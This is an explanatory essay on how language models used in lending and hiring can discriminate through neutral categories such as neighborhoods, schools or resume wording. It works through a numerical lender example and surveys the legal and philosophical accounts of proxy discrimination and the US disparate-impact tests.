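# Discrimination by Proxy in Language Models' Judgments About Neighborhoods, Occupations and Other Neutral Categories

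## How can a preference between neutral categories discriminate?

Discrimination by proxy puts a group of people at a disadvantage through a criterion that doesn't mention the group. In redlining, the best-known case, US mortgage lenders rejected applicants based on their neighborhood. Because segregation had sorted neighborhoods by race, the rejections fell heavily on Black families. A large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue and answer text, can produce the same pattern. When a bank or an employer uses such a model to rank applicants, it may rank residents of one neighborhood above those of another, even if neither the question nor the answer mentions race.

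A protected group consists of people who share a trait on which the law restricts decisions. The traits vary by statute, and Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* lists the main American ones: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin; the Fair Housing Act adds familial status; and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with disabilities. A neutral category is one that doesn't refer to any such trait, such as a neighborhood, an occupation or a school. A model preference is a model's consistent tendency to rate, rank or choose one option above another. The term doesn't imply feelings or intentions. A model that approves people from one side of town more often across repeated trials has a preference in this sense, whatever the cause.

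US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. According to *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), a plaintiff can bring either kind of claim over credit pricing. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, equates indirect discrimination with disparate impact, which the law judges by its effects regardless of intent. A preference between neighborhoods will usually raise a question of disparate impact. The exception is a lender who picks a postcode in order to keep a group out, which is deliberate discrimination.

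### Two neighborhoods, worked through

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or reject 2,000 applicants, half from a neighborhood called North and half from one called South. The lender gives the model each applicant's neighborhood but not whether the applicant belongs to group A or group B. The model approves 60% of the applicants from North and 30% of those from South, and within each neighborhood it approves groups A and B at the same rate.

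| | Group A applicants | Group A approved | Group B applicants | Group B approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 800 | 480 | 200 | 120 |
| South | 300 | 90 | 700 | 210 |
| Both | 1,100 | 570 (51.8%) | 900 | 330 (36.7%) |

The first two rows show no difference between the groups. But in the bottom row, group A's approval rate is about 15 points higher, because most of A lives where approval rates are higher.

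The general rule takes two lines. Call the approval rates in the two neighborhoods *n* and *s*, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of group A and group B that live in North. Group A's overall rate is a weighted average of the two neighborhood rates, and so is group B's:

rate for A = *a* × *n* + (1 − *a*) × *s* = *s* + *a* × (*n* − *s*)

rate for B = *b* × *n* + (1 − *b*) × *s* = *s* + *b* × (*n* − *s*)

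Subtracting the second from the first removes the lone *s* and leaves

group gap = (*a* − *b*) × (*n* − *s*)

Here *a* is 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and *b* is 200 out of 900, or 22.2%. Multiplying the difference of about 50.5 points by the model's 30-point approval gap gives roughly 15 points.

The gap is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If the same share of each group lived in North, the model's preference would still disadvantage people in South, but it would create no gap between the groups. Under complete segregation, the gap would be the full 30 points. If A and B traded places, the same preference would favor B. The size and direction of the harm therefore depend on where each group lives as well as on the model. A lender could use the same model, with the same preference, in two cities and get a large gap between groups in one and none in the other.

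The rule holds only when approval depends on the category and nothing else that differs between the groups. Suppose the model also uses another clue, and approves 62% of group A and 52% of group B within North. North's overall rate is still 60%, but the gap between the groups grows to 18.4 points, and the formula accounts for only 15 of them.

In the original table, the model treats an A and a B from the same street identically, so the example is not a plain case of disparate treatment. But the 15-point gap between As and Bs remains. Whether a gap of that size would concern a court depends on legal thresholds and on the lender's reasons for using the criterion.

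### Why leaving the group out does not remove it

The lender in the example kept the group out of the prompt, but the neighborhood carries much of the same information. Guessing that every applicant from North is in group A and every applicant from South is in group B would be right for 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants, or 75%. Guessing group A for everyone would be right for only 55%.

This is called redundant encoding. Other data in the record already contain a person's group membership, so deleting the explicit label removes little information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early computer science paper on the subject, describes how redundant encoding defeats "fairness through blindness", the idea that a decision-maker can be fair by ignoring race or sex, and lists redlining as a well-known form. The standard reference in legal scholarship, Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate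 Impact* (2016), adds that the fields that reveal group membership are often relevant to the decision too, so withholding them makes decisions less accurate. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes this point at length.

A record with many fields can reveal more about a person's group than any single field does. If groups A and B are the same size and a clue is twice as common in A as in B, seeing it once raises the odds that a person belongs to A from even to 2 to 1. Five such clues, if independent of one another within each group, raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

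That argument relies heavily on the features being independent, and in real data they often aren't. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) estimated race from the health records of about 5.2 million American patients. They started with names and addresses, then added more than 1,000 other features, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs and diagnoses. The additions told them little more about a patient's race, and their estimates stayed noisy. One likely reason is that the features overlap, so each new one mostly repeats information the others already contain. More data therefore doesn't always reveal race, and how much a record reveals has to be checked case by case. The finding is only partly reassuring, though, because the estimates started from names and addresses, and loan and job applications normally include both.

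Blindness to sensitive traits is even harder to achieve with language models, because their input is free text rather than a fixed set of columns. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that their design makes such unawareness unattainable. Sensitive traits appear throughout ordinary writing, and removing them distorts the text. In a language with gendered nouns, such as German or Spanish, removing gender could require new vocabulary.

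A resume can reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender to a language model even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless resumes for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. Language models then guessed each applicant's ethnicity and gender. Their F1 scores, which measure classification quality and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. In tests with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. They didn't help with gender (0.474), but the score rose to 0.774 when activities were added, to 0.861 with volunteering as well, and to 0.980 once hobbies were also included. The researchers deliberately chose recognizable, stereotyped markers, so these scores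 will overstate what a typical resume reveals.

In the other experiment, the models themselves produced the clues. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had several models write German resumes from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing every profile with 40 different names. After the names were removed and gendered word forms neutralized, a simple classifier could still reliably tell the resumes written for women's names from those written for men's, because the models had chosen slightly different words among formally neutral equivalents. Ethnicity left a much weaker trace. An employer who anonymizes such a resume afterwards removes the name but not its effect on the wording.

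### Where the preferences come from, and whom they reach

Group membership that can be inferred from other fields does no harm until those fields influence a judgment. In the example, they do so through the model's 30-point preference for North. A model can acquire such a preference without anyone choosing it.

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then tune it on example answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better (post-training). Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that preferences from pretraining persist through post-training. They studied reward models, which developers build on top of pretrained models and use to score candidate answers during post-training. Among replies to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions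 of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models.

Tuning can also add preferences. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, made training sets in which the share of answers typical of one demographic group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, the tuned models favored the majority side more strongly than their training data did. Having the model reason before it answered mostly removed this excess, but its answers still followed the mix in the training data. Such preferences can also persist. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that tuning on example answers largely sets a model's values and that later preference tuning, with the usual datasets,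 mostly reinforces them.

These studies measured opinions and favorite words, not ratings of neighborhoods, so they apply to neighborhoods only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable because some places appear in text alongside good schools and others alongside crime reports, and a system that learns from text could easily learn those associations.

The preferences affect people when someone uses a model's judgment to sort them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, note that researchers already evaluate language models for deciding whom a hospital treats first, who gets a loan offer and who gets an interview. Swisher describes a lawsuit over automated hiring brought by Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over forty and has a disability. Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through the screening platform of the software company Workday and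 got none of them. He alleges that the algorithm filtered out applicants like him. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but those of disparate impact were still pending when Swisher wrote. The effect of housing advice is harder to see because no one applies or gets rejected. But if a chatbot recommends North over South to thousands of people looking for a home, it can shift where they search.

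### Three explanations for the same table

The lender now knows that the model approves 60% of applicants from North and 30% from South, and that group B's overall approval rate is 15 points lower. At least three explanations fit those numbers.

North may predict the outcome. Perhaps 60% of applicants from North and 30% from South would repay, regardless of group, for reasons such as a factory closure in South. Then the model is using real information, and the group gap is a side effect of who lives where. The *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) describes a similar case in hiring. A company called Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of who would quit, but dropped the measure, knowing that residential segregation could tie it closely to race.

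Or North may be a proxy for group A. The model might have learned from the lender's past decisions, in which loan officers approved 72% of group A and 12% of group B, wherever the applicants lived. North, which is 80% A, would then have a past approval rate of 60%, and South, which is 30% A, a rate of 30%. A model given neighborhoods but not groups would learn these rates, which are the two in the example. Neighborhood would predict approval only because it correlates with group. Because that correlation is imperfect, the model's gap between the groups would be 15 points, smaller than the officers' 60. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications, modeled on its earlier admissions. As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

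Or the model may favor North only because it has more flattering associations with the name. This could happen even if repayment were identical in the two neighborhoods and no biased record lay behind the preference. Models do sometimes give weight to irrelevant fields. In a simulated patient-ranking task, Wu and Xiao found that four language models changed their choices when group-linked fields changed, even though those fields had no bearing on who was sicker. If a lender's model favored North this way, Group B would lose as much as in the other two cases, and the lender would gain nothing.

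The explanations can also be true together. Living in North may predict repayment today because lenders withheld credit from South for decades. The prediction would then be accurate because of past discrimination. People disagree about whether that makes the neighborhood a proxy, partly because they disagree about what "proxy" should mean.

To find out which of the three explanations is right, the lender would need repayment records split by group within each neighborhood. More approval data would not help, since all three explanations lead to the same approvals. Overall repayment rates for the two neighborhoods would not be enough either, because a difference between the groups can produce a difference between the neighborhoods, as it did with the loan officers. Many lenders cannot split their records this way because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, some do not collect data on race and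 federal rules forbid others to.

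## When does a neutral category count as a proxy for a protected group?

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes one trait a proxy for another, and the answer determines whether living in South is a proxy for belonging to group B. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) uses P for the neutral trait that might be a proxy, S for the protected trait it might stand in for, and T for the target, the outcome that the decision-maker wants to predict or select for. For the lender, P is the neighborhood, S is the group and T is repayment.

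Hellman, a law professor, explains that US law requires a very strong justification for a decision based on a protected trait. A decision based on an ordinary neutral trait needs a justification only if it disproportionately harms one group, and that justification can be much weaker. Someone who calls a neutral trait a proxy for a protected one is usually claiming that the law should treat it like the protected trait.

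Four cases come up again and again in what follows:

- **The support group.** The law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. Its algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease.
- **Unintentional redlining.** A bank's algorithm has no data on race. It uses zip codes to predict repayment, and so turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers.
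- **The women's colleges.** A hiring system marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith.
- **The veterans' preference.** A state gives veterans priority for public jobs at a time when nearly all veterans are men.

### Correlation is too cheap

The simplest account is that P is a proxy for S whenever the two correlate. All four cases then involve proxies, but so does nearly everything else, since almost any two interesting facts about people correlate at least weakly, as Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*. Tschantz also gives an example where even a strong correlation seems irrelevant. A genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele correlates with race, but someone who uses the test to predict sickle cell anemia isn't using it as a stand-in for race, because the allele and the disease are much more closely related to each other than either is to race.

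Correlation also depends on the population measured. Tschantz imagines a trait that has no correlation with S worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company markets a hiring tool based on this trait worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, whether the tool uses a proxy depends on which population is chosen, and the concept of correlation provides no basis for choosing.

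Tschantz credits Kraemer and colleagues with a narrower definition, in which P is a proxy only if S is more closely associated with T than P is. This excludes the sickle cell test. It also shifts the focus from the link between P and S to why P predicts T, which is where the best-known legal account starts.

### Predicting the outcome through the protected trait

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from that harm. This can happen because someone wants to harm the group, or without any such intent when membership in the group predicts the outcome of interest in a way that no permissible data capture more directly.

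In their version of the support group case, a Facebook group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts insurance claims because members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer's model controlled for genetic predisposition, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so on their account it is a proxy for genes. Yet it is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans, because controlling for race would leave membership as predictive as before. The same category can therefore be a proxy for one protected trait and not for another, and the size of the harm doesn't determine which.

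The same check distinguishes two of the explanations for the lender's table. If the model learned from loan officers who decided by group alone, neighborhood does not help predict approval among applicants of the same group, so it is a proxy. If a factory closure cut repayment for everyone in South, North does 30 points better than South within each group, so neighborhood is not a proxy.

Hellman objects that this account excludes unintentional redlining, although redlining is the case most people think of first. Zip codes correlate with wealth and income as well as race, so a zip code would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race, which means the account doesn't count it as a proxy.

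The objection is weaker than it looks, because Hellman takes the account to require that P predict T *only* through S, whereas Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". Suppose that living in North raises repayment by 10 points within each group, and that group A repays 40 points more often than group B within each neighborhood. North is 80% A and South is 30% A, so the difference in makeup adds half of the 40 points, or 20, and the total gap between the neighborhoods is again 30 points. Controlling for group would shrink the gap to 10 points. Neighborhood therefore fails the "only" version, but it passes the "in part" version if nothing permissible in the lender's data, such as income, would account for the 20 points more directly.

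But the "in part" version counts a category as a proxy whether it owes 1% or 90% of its predictive power to race. The account therefore needs a threshold, and it isn't obvious how to choose one.

The women's colleges raise another problem for the "only" version. If the hiring system learned from recruiters who marked down all women, the college stops predicting rejection once one controls for sex, so it counts as a proxy. But if the recruiters marked down only women from women's colleges, the college would still predict rejection after controlling for sex, and so would not count as a proxy. That seems wrong, since a dislike of women's colleges is hardly less tied to sex than a dislike of all women.

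### A history of discrimination

On another view, which Hellman proposed and then criticized, P is a proxy for S when the two correlate because of a history of discrimination or injustice. Zip codes easily qualify because of residential segregation.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a related view in "The Hard Proxy Problem" (2025). As Hellman quotes it, P is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a "causal-explanatory chain" that began with discrimination against the protected group. Johnson doesn't require P to correlate with the group today. If a lender avoids South because of a reputation that dates from redlining, South could still be a proxy on this theory, even if the same share of groups A and B now lives in North and a preference for North creates no gap between them. This will puzzle someone who cares mainly about present harm, but it may not puzzle someone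 who cares about whether the lender is perpetuating past discrimination.

The historical account also applies to the veterans and the colleges, though some people will dislike the result. The armed forces kept women out of most positions, so veterans were mostly men. Women's colleges developed when many other colleges admitted only men. On this account, veteran status and attendance at a women's college are both plausible proxies for sex, whatever the state or the employer intended.

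A support group for people with a genetic disease is a counterexample to the view that a category is a proxy only if discrimination explains its connection to the protected group. As Hellman argues, people with the disease would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them. Discrimination doesn't explain why the group's members have the genes they have, yet charging them more looks very much like charging them for their genes. A women's choir is another counterexample. An employer who rejected all its members would exclude only women, and anyone could see the connection with sex without knowing why the choir was founded.

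### What the decision-maker was trying to do

On the intentional account, P is a proxy for S only if someone chose P because of its link with S. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every candidate who was not a veteran. The preference covered about 60% of the state's public jobs, and Hellman reports that 97.7% of veterans nationally were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score for a state job in 1971, but the state listed her sixth, behind five male veterans. On a 1973 list she ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower than she did.

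A lower court struck the preference down, reasoning that its effect on women was too inevitable to be unintended. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that legislators can foresee a harm without intending it, and that the Constitution forbids a neutral law of this kind only if they chose it at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to women. The Court also noted that the law put the many men who weren't veterans at the same disadvantage.

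Nearly all veterans were men, but many men weren't veterans, so the link was strong in only one direction. Some computer scientists require it to hold in both. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta 2017) defines a proxy as an intermediate computation that perfectly predicts the protected trait and causally affects the output, and Tschantz explains that in the formal version the trait must also predict the proxy. A looser version measures how closely each predicts the other. Veteran status isn't a proxy under the strict definition, and neither is a Wellesley degree, since very few women went to Wellesley. That definition therefore does little to address the case of the woman who lost the job because of her Wellesley degree.

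*Feeney* decided a constitutional claim. Feeney brought none under Title VII, which exempts veterans' preferences, so the decision leaves open how disparate-impact statutes treat neutral criteria. Its account of proxies is still attractive, because almost every public policy affects some groups more than others, and a legislature that had to defend each one as if it named race or sex could do very little. But under this account the support group, the bank's zip codes and the women's colleges don't count as proxies, because nobody chose those criteria in order to reach a protected trait.

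| Case | Predicts T only through S | Past discrimination explains the link | Chosen because of S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support group | Proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| Unintentional redlining | Not a proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Women's colleges | Depends on what the system learned | Plausibly a proxy | Not a proxy |
| Veterans' preference | Not a proxy | Plausibly a proxy | Not a proxy |

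The verdicts in the top two rows are Hellman's, and the last verdict in the bottom row is the Supreme Court's. The others follow from the definitions. For example, the bottom-left verdict follows because the state wanted to reward military service, and the preference would have done that just as well if half of all veterans had been women.

Anyone who thinks that both the insurer and the bank are using proxies can't accept any single column.

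### Proxies by degree

Tschantz breaks the published definitions into a small number of relationships instead of looking for a single condition. The most basic is capacity, meaning how accurately the proxy P can recreate the protected attribute S, for which researchers have several numerical measures. A second is use, meaning that P influences the decision. A third is impact, meaning that the decisions end up associated with S.

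All three conditions hold for the lender. An applicant's neighborhood is a good indicator of their group, the model's approvals depend on neighborhood, and group B fares worse.

Other relationships concern *why* these hold. One is that the use of P, rather than some other part of the model, produces the impact. A second is that the model uses P because P can recreate S, which Tschantz reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring. A third is that the model uses P only because S is unavailable. The second can hold without the third. Suppose a program gives some weight to every field that correlates with repayment. If neighborhood correlates with repayment because of race, the program uses neighborhood for its link with race. But it would still use neighborhood if someone added race to the data, so neighborhood isn't a substitute for race.

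Tschantz concludes that no combination of these relationships is clearly necessary and sufficient. The term fits better as more of them hold and as they hold more strongly, but there is no natural cutoff. Tschantz also doubts that researchers should try to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such, because they would have to either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

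This seems to describe accurately how people use the word, but it doesn't much help a judge who has to decide whether the bank's zip codes get the scrutiny that race would get.

### What the concept is for

Hellman thinks that people were asking the judge's question all along. People use "proxy" in the statistical, historical and intentional senses, and no further fact about the word makes one of them correct. In the support group case, Hellman argues, readers are really considering whether the law should treat higher prices for members as if they were higher prices for people with certain genes. A *normative* proxy is a P that deserves the same scrutiny as S. Using such a P is not necessarily wrong, because even S is sometimes a justified basis for a decision.

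Hellman suspects that Johnson's theory also tracks this normative question. Johnson presents the theory as a description of what proxies are, but relies on whether a case feels "morally dubious" to identify them.

What makes something a normative proxy depends on the practice. Hellman draws a comparison with voting. Sarah can't attend her club's meeting, so she authorizes Paul to vote for her. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, regardless of how well his opinions correlate with hers. Now suppose the club's president picks the stand-ins, and absent members have no say in how the stand-ins vote. If the point of a vote is that members exercise their own autonomy, these stand-ins aren't proxies in the sense that matters, even if the club's rules call them proxies. Applying the same reasoning to discrimination requires knowing what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits.

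People define discrimination differently depending on what they take "because" to mean in "treated worse because of race". Hellman describes an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring. Without realizing it, he sees Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is Black, and he hires Jane, who is white. On the *reasons* view, Jack hasn't discriminated by race, since he didn't think race was one of his reasons. On the *causes* view he has, since Jamal's race caused the lower rating. If the reasons view is right, only the intentional account of proxies can be right. The causes view is compatible with all three accounts and excludes only traits with no causal connection to S.

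Choosing among those three requires knowing why traits like race and sex are protected. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to express contempt for them. P is then a normative proxy if using it expresses something similar. Wellesley is widely known to be a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women, and the degree is a proxy for sex. Zip codes are a less clear case, but Hellman finds them a plausible proxy for race because the public associates lending by zip code with racial exclusion. The history matters here only insofar as it affects what people now take the practice to mean.

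Hellman doesn't defend this theory of protection in the article, and other theories would give other results. Prince and Schwarcz list several goals of antidiscrimination laws, including sharing risk and reversing the effects of past discrimination. If a ban on genetic pricing exists so that people share the risk of bad genes, an insurer defeats it by basing prices on membership in the support group, even if there is no history of injustice. If a ban on racial discrimination in lending exists partly to undo segregation, the history of zip codes becomes central. Different statutes may therefore call for different accounts of proxy discrimination, which would explain why the support group and zip code examples favor opposing accounts.

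In some cases P is so close to S that it seems wrong to say P "stands in" for S. Wheelchair use, for example, could be a proxy for disability or simply part of it. Hellman's approach makes this distinction less important, because an employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users faces the same scrutiny either way. European law reaches a similar result on different grounds. *Dekker* (1990), as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) recounts, established that pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex, so a decision based on pregnancy is direct discrimination whatever the employer's motive. *Protecting Protected Characteristics* (2024) criticizes the opposite tendency in American employment law, where an employer can often discriminate lawfully if a suitable proxy is available.

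### Neutral criteria that favor a disadvantaged group

In the cases so far, the neutral criterion harms the group people usually worry about, but it can also help that group. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended racial preferences in university admissions. Suppose a college responds by favoring first-generation students, whose parents didn't graduate from college, in order to admit more Black and Latino applicants. Is first-generation status a proxy for race?

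For the Trump administration, whether a neutral category counts as an unlawful proxy depends on the institution's intention. In a memorandum of July 29, 2025, to recipients of federal funding, Attorney General Pam Bondi gave "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples of neutral criteria that can function as proxies. Under the memorandum, as Hellman quotes it, such criteria violate federal law if an institution designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. The law firm Pillsbury reads the document as partly restating long-standing interpretations, but also as an important shift in enforcement priorities.

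The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Releases Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) describes the best practices in the memorandum as non-binding. It also tells recipients not to discriminate, regardless of a program's "labels, objectives, or intentions". This is consistent with a rule about intention, because the intention to select by race makes a neutral criterion unlawful even if the ultimate purpose is good.

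The memorandum makes the intention sufficient, which goes further than *Feeney*, where the Court made it necessary. Hellman regards existing law as unclear on whether the intention is sufficient, and legal scholars have argued both sides.

Suppose two colleges favor first-generation students, one for the sake of racial diversity and the other because the students' parents couldn't guide them through an application. The two may admit exactly the same people, yet under the memorandum's rule only the first is using a proxy. A defender of the rule can reply that the law often treats the same act differently depending on its purpose, and that a ban on racial preferences would mean little if a college could get around it with a well-chosen neutral label. A civil rights lawyer would say the same about a bank that used zip codes to keep Black borrowers out. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students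 For Fair Admissions* makes the related point that the abuse of proxies isn't confined to one political view of affirmative action.

The other accounts don't fit neatly with any political position either. Past discrimination in education helps explain why first-generation status correlates with race, so on a historical account it looks like a proxy for race at both colleges, even the one that adopted it without considering race. People who like the historical account because it counts redlining as proxy discrimination may not welcome that result. But on Hellman's expressive theory, first-generation status isn't a normative proxy, even when a college adopts it for its racial effect, because it lacks race's power to demean.

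### What each account implies for a language model

On the intentional account, a language model almost never uses a proxy by itself. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI can't intentionally discriminate independently of any human. Hellman reaches the same conclusion from the reasons view, but leaves open whether some algorithmic processes are enough like acting for a reason. Tschantz sees no philosophical bar to ascribing intentions to things that aren't alive. Until someone shows that a model can have intentions or act for reasons, we have to look at the intentions of people. A manager who tells a model to favor North in order to keep group B out has the required intention, but one who discovers the 15-point gap and keeps the model because it is cheap probably doesn't, since that manager acts, in the terms of *Feeney*, in spite of the harm.

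The statistical account suits systems trained to predict a particular outcome. Prince and Schwarcz argue that such systems will almost inevitably find proxies if S carries predictive information that no permissible data capture directly, and that removing the obvious proxies only leads the systems to less obvious ones. The account is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which was trained to predict text and whose training data may not include any repayment records.

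Applying the account requires deciding what T is. If T is repayment, the lender can control for group in its own records. The result would show whether neighborhood could serve as a proxy for the group, but not why the model relies on it. If the model's preference comes only from flattering associations with North's name, neighborhood doesn't help predict repayment and the account doesn't apply, although group B loses just as much. If T is the next word in a text, the question is whether the model picked up its preference because neighborhood names appear alongside words about race. Tschantz suggests a suitable experiment for simpler systems, which is to train one model on data where P can recreate S and another on data where it can't, then compare them. But there is no standard way to remove that link even from a table of data, and removing it from a large language model's training text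 and then retraining the model would be far harder.

The historical account fits language models most naturally, because they learn from text that people wrote in segregated cities about each other's neighborhoods, jobs and schools. But discrimination has left some trace on most writing about places and work, so a determined critic could trace almost any ranking back to it. The account therefore needs evidence that discrimination shaped the particular preference. Otherwise, every preference a model has between neighborhoods would count as a proxy, including one that arose because a name sounded pleasant.

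On Hellman's view, a model can use proxies, since causes are enough and nobody has to intend anything. The expressive half of her theory is harder to apply. The anonymized German resumes that Leininger and colleagues studied still carried traces of the applicant's gender in small choices among neutral words. Suppose a hiring model marks down the wording typical of the women's resumes. No reader would take a preference for one neutral word over another as an insult to women, so the wording seems not to be a normative proxy for sex. Prince and Schwarcz would call it a proxy if it predicted the outcome only because it tracked sex. The clues that a language model picks up are often of this kind, too slight for a person to notice, and the two theories classify them differently. A woman who lost a job this way could still bring a disparate impact claim without having to settle what a proxy is.

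## How does the law test a neutral criterion that harms a group?

In a disparate impact claim, a rejected applicant from South first has to show that one of the lender's practices causes a disparity between the groups. The lender then has to justify the practice.

### Griggs and the three-step test

American courts trace this kind of claim to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Before 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, hired Black workers only into its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. The company required a high school diploma for the better departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. Neither requirement mentioned race, but in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The work didn't seem to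 require a diploma either, since white employees who had started before the rule were doing the same jobs well without one.

The lower courts found that the company hadn't adopted the requirements in order to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled for the workers, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless they are related to job performance.

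Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, a critic of the doctrine, summarizes the test in three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the person suing must show that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

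### Which practice?

Workers who challenge a neutral criterion must identify the practice that caused the disparity, not just point to the makeup of the workforce. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaska salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers most of the others. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the workers had to identify the hiring practices that produced this pattern. In 1991 Congress overrode the decision's rule on who has to prove the business justification, but left this requirement in place. It also added an exception that lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

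That exception could matter a great deal for language models. If a lender uses a points system, anyone who has the formula can see how many points living in North is worth. A language model processes the whole application at once, and no line of its code deals with neighborhoods, so a plaintiff could argue that the practice is the use of the model as a whole. The lender could reply that the parts are separable because someone with access to the model can change only the neighborhood and see whether the answer changes. That reply is less persuasive if the lender won't give the plaintiff access.

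A plaintiff can also challenge a single stage of a longer process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then favored Black candidates among those who had passed, and promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the exam bring their claim. By the same reasoning, an employer can't defend a screening model just by showing that recruiters evened out the numbers later.

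### How large does the gap have to be?

Title VII doesn't set a numerical threshold for disparate impact. The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get the job or the approval. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of a disparate impact.

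The Guidelines apply to employment. If the 2,000 people from North and South had been applying for jobs instead of loans, the selection rate would have been 36.7% for group B and 51.8% for group A. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.71, which is below 0.8.

Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant both statistically and practically, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. A gap is statistically significant if chance could not easily explain it. In the example, the model approves 900 of the 2,000 applicants, or 45%. If every applicant had the same 45% chance, the approval rates of groups of these sizes would still typically differ by about 2.2 points, the standard error. The actual gap of 15.2 points is 6.8 times as large. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference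 of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation, and courts have applied that rule to employment cases.

The ratio and the significance test can disagree, as variations on the example show:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio of rates | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 570 of 1,100 (51.8%) | 330 of 900 (36.7%) | 0.71 | 6.8 |
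| Both neighborhoods' rates 40 points higher | 1,010 of 1,100 (91.8%) | 690 of 900 (76.7%) | 0.83 | 9.4 |
| Only 20 applicants | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| 200,000 applicants, small gap | 55,000 of 110,000 (50%) | 43,200 of 90,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 8.9 |

With 20 applicants, the ratio is worse than in the original example, but chance could easily have produced it. Approving one more person from group B would raise the ratio to 0.81. With 200,000 applicants, chance is a very poor explanation even for a two-point gap, which many people would consider unimportant. When software screens people in enormous numbers, almost any difference will therefore be statistically significant.

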